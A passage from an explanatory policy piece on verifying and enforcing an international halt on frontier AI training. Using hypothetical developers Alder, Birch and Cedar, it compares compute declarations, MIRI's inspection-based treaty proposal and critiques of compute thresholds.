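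The details would also help officials spot a false report. Alder's 120,000 chips, running for 48 days at 40% of their peak, perform about 2 × 10^26 operations. If Alder had declared half that amount, an official could ask what the chips were doing for the rest of the time. Belfield accepts that dates and locations can be commercially sensitive or help attackers, and suggests disclosing them, where necessary, only to governments.

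Heim and Koessler offer more limited support for using these rules in a halt. They treat compute only as a first filter, so they think what a developer has to do about the risks should normally depend on other evidence. They would allow precautions based on compute alone if regulators could later lift those that proved unnecessary. A pause of a few months while evaluators tested the three models might fit this approach, but a decades-long ban based only on compute would not.

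MIRI argues that declarations can't provide enough assurance for an international halt. It expects China and the United States to suspect each other of hiding chips. Tracking only new chips wouldn't solve this, because existing ones could still train a dangerous model. MIRI's draft treaty would therefore have governments find large clusters, move smaller ones into monitored buildings, and give inspectors ongoing physical access at first.

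Countries could also demand inspections of suspicious sites, as they can under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain.

These measures address problems that reports don't solve in all three cases. Inspectors could check whether Alder had stopped. Officials could find Cedar without its cooperation by searching for clusters. If Malaysia had signed the treaty, it would have to answer questions about Birch by 12 December, ten days before training was due to end. If it hadn't, the other countries would have to rely on pressure, such as sanctions or limits on chip exports.

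MIRI's plan could begin without new technology. Barnett and colleagues give their highest readiness grade to periodic inspections of data centres and continuing government monitoring of them. To use these measures, governments mainly still need legal authority and the agreement of other countries. Malo Bourgon of MIRI similarly told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the world needed the ability to verify and enforce agreements to stop frontier development, and added, "We're not there yet," according to openparliament.ca.

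MIRI and Belfield disagree less than this suggests. MIRI supported Commerce's reporting rule, and its draft treaty calls mandatory reporting a foundation for bringing chips under monitoring. In the second stage of MIRI's plan, the United States and China would notify each other before major training runs. MIRI treats such reports as a first step that does not replace inspection.

Al Ramiah and colleagues explain that a halt needs more than reports, because companies can ignore rules that aren't enforced and secretly evade them if nobody checks compliance. The imagined halt has both problems. It is unclear whether officials could order Alder to stop, and they would struggle to prove that it had.

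Other critics doubt that governments should use compute as a trigger at all. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer from the AI company Cohere, draws on a 2024 paper by Sara Hooker to argue that compute measures neither capability nor risk. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point to Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. They also worry that developers will stop training just below a threshold to avoid regulation, even if more training would make the model safer.

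This objection matters little on the first morning because none of the three models is finished, so officials can't judge them by their final capabilities. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that compute is a practical point for verification because frontier AI needs huge amounts of it and large-scale development is detectable. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the limited role they give to thresholds.

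The critics' argument becomes stronger the longer a halt lasts. Alder could use its existing models to produce training data for a new one while keeping total compute below 10^25 FLOP. The new model might be as dangerous as one the halt forbids. Meanwhile, a developer training a large but harmless model would have to stop.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe state laws that instead regulate how companies use AI, for example in hiring or lending. Such laws may better suit the risks of those uses, but officials could not use them to identify Alder's, Birch's or Cedar's model, because nobody is using any of the models yet.
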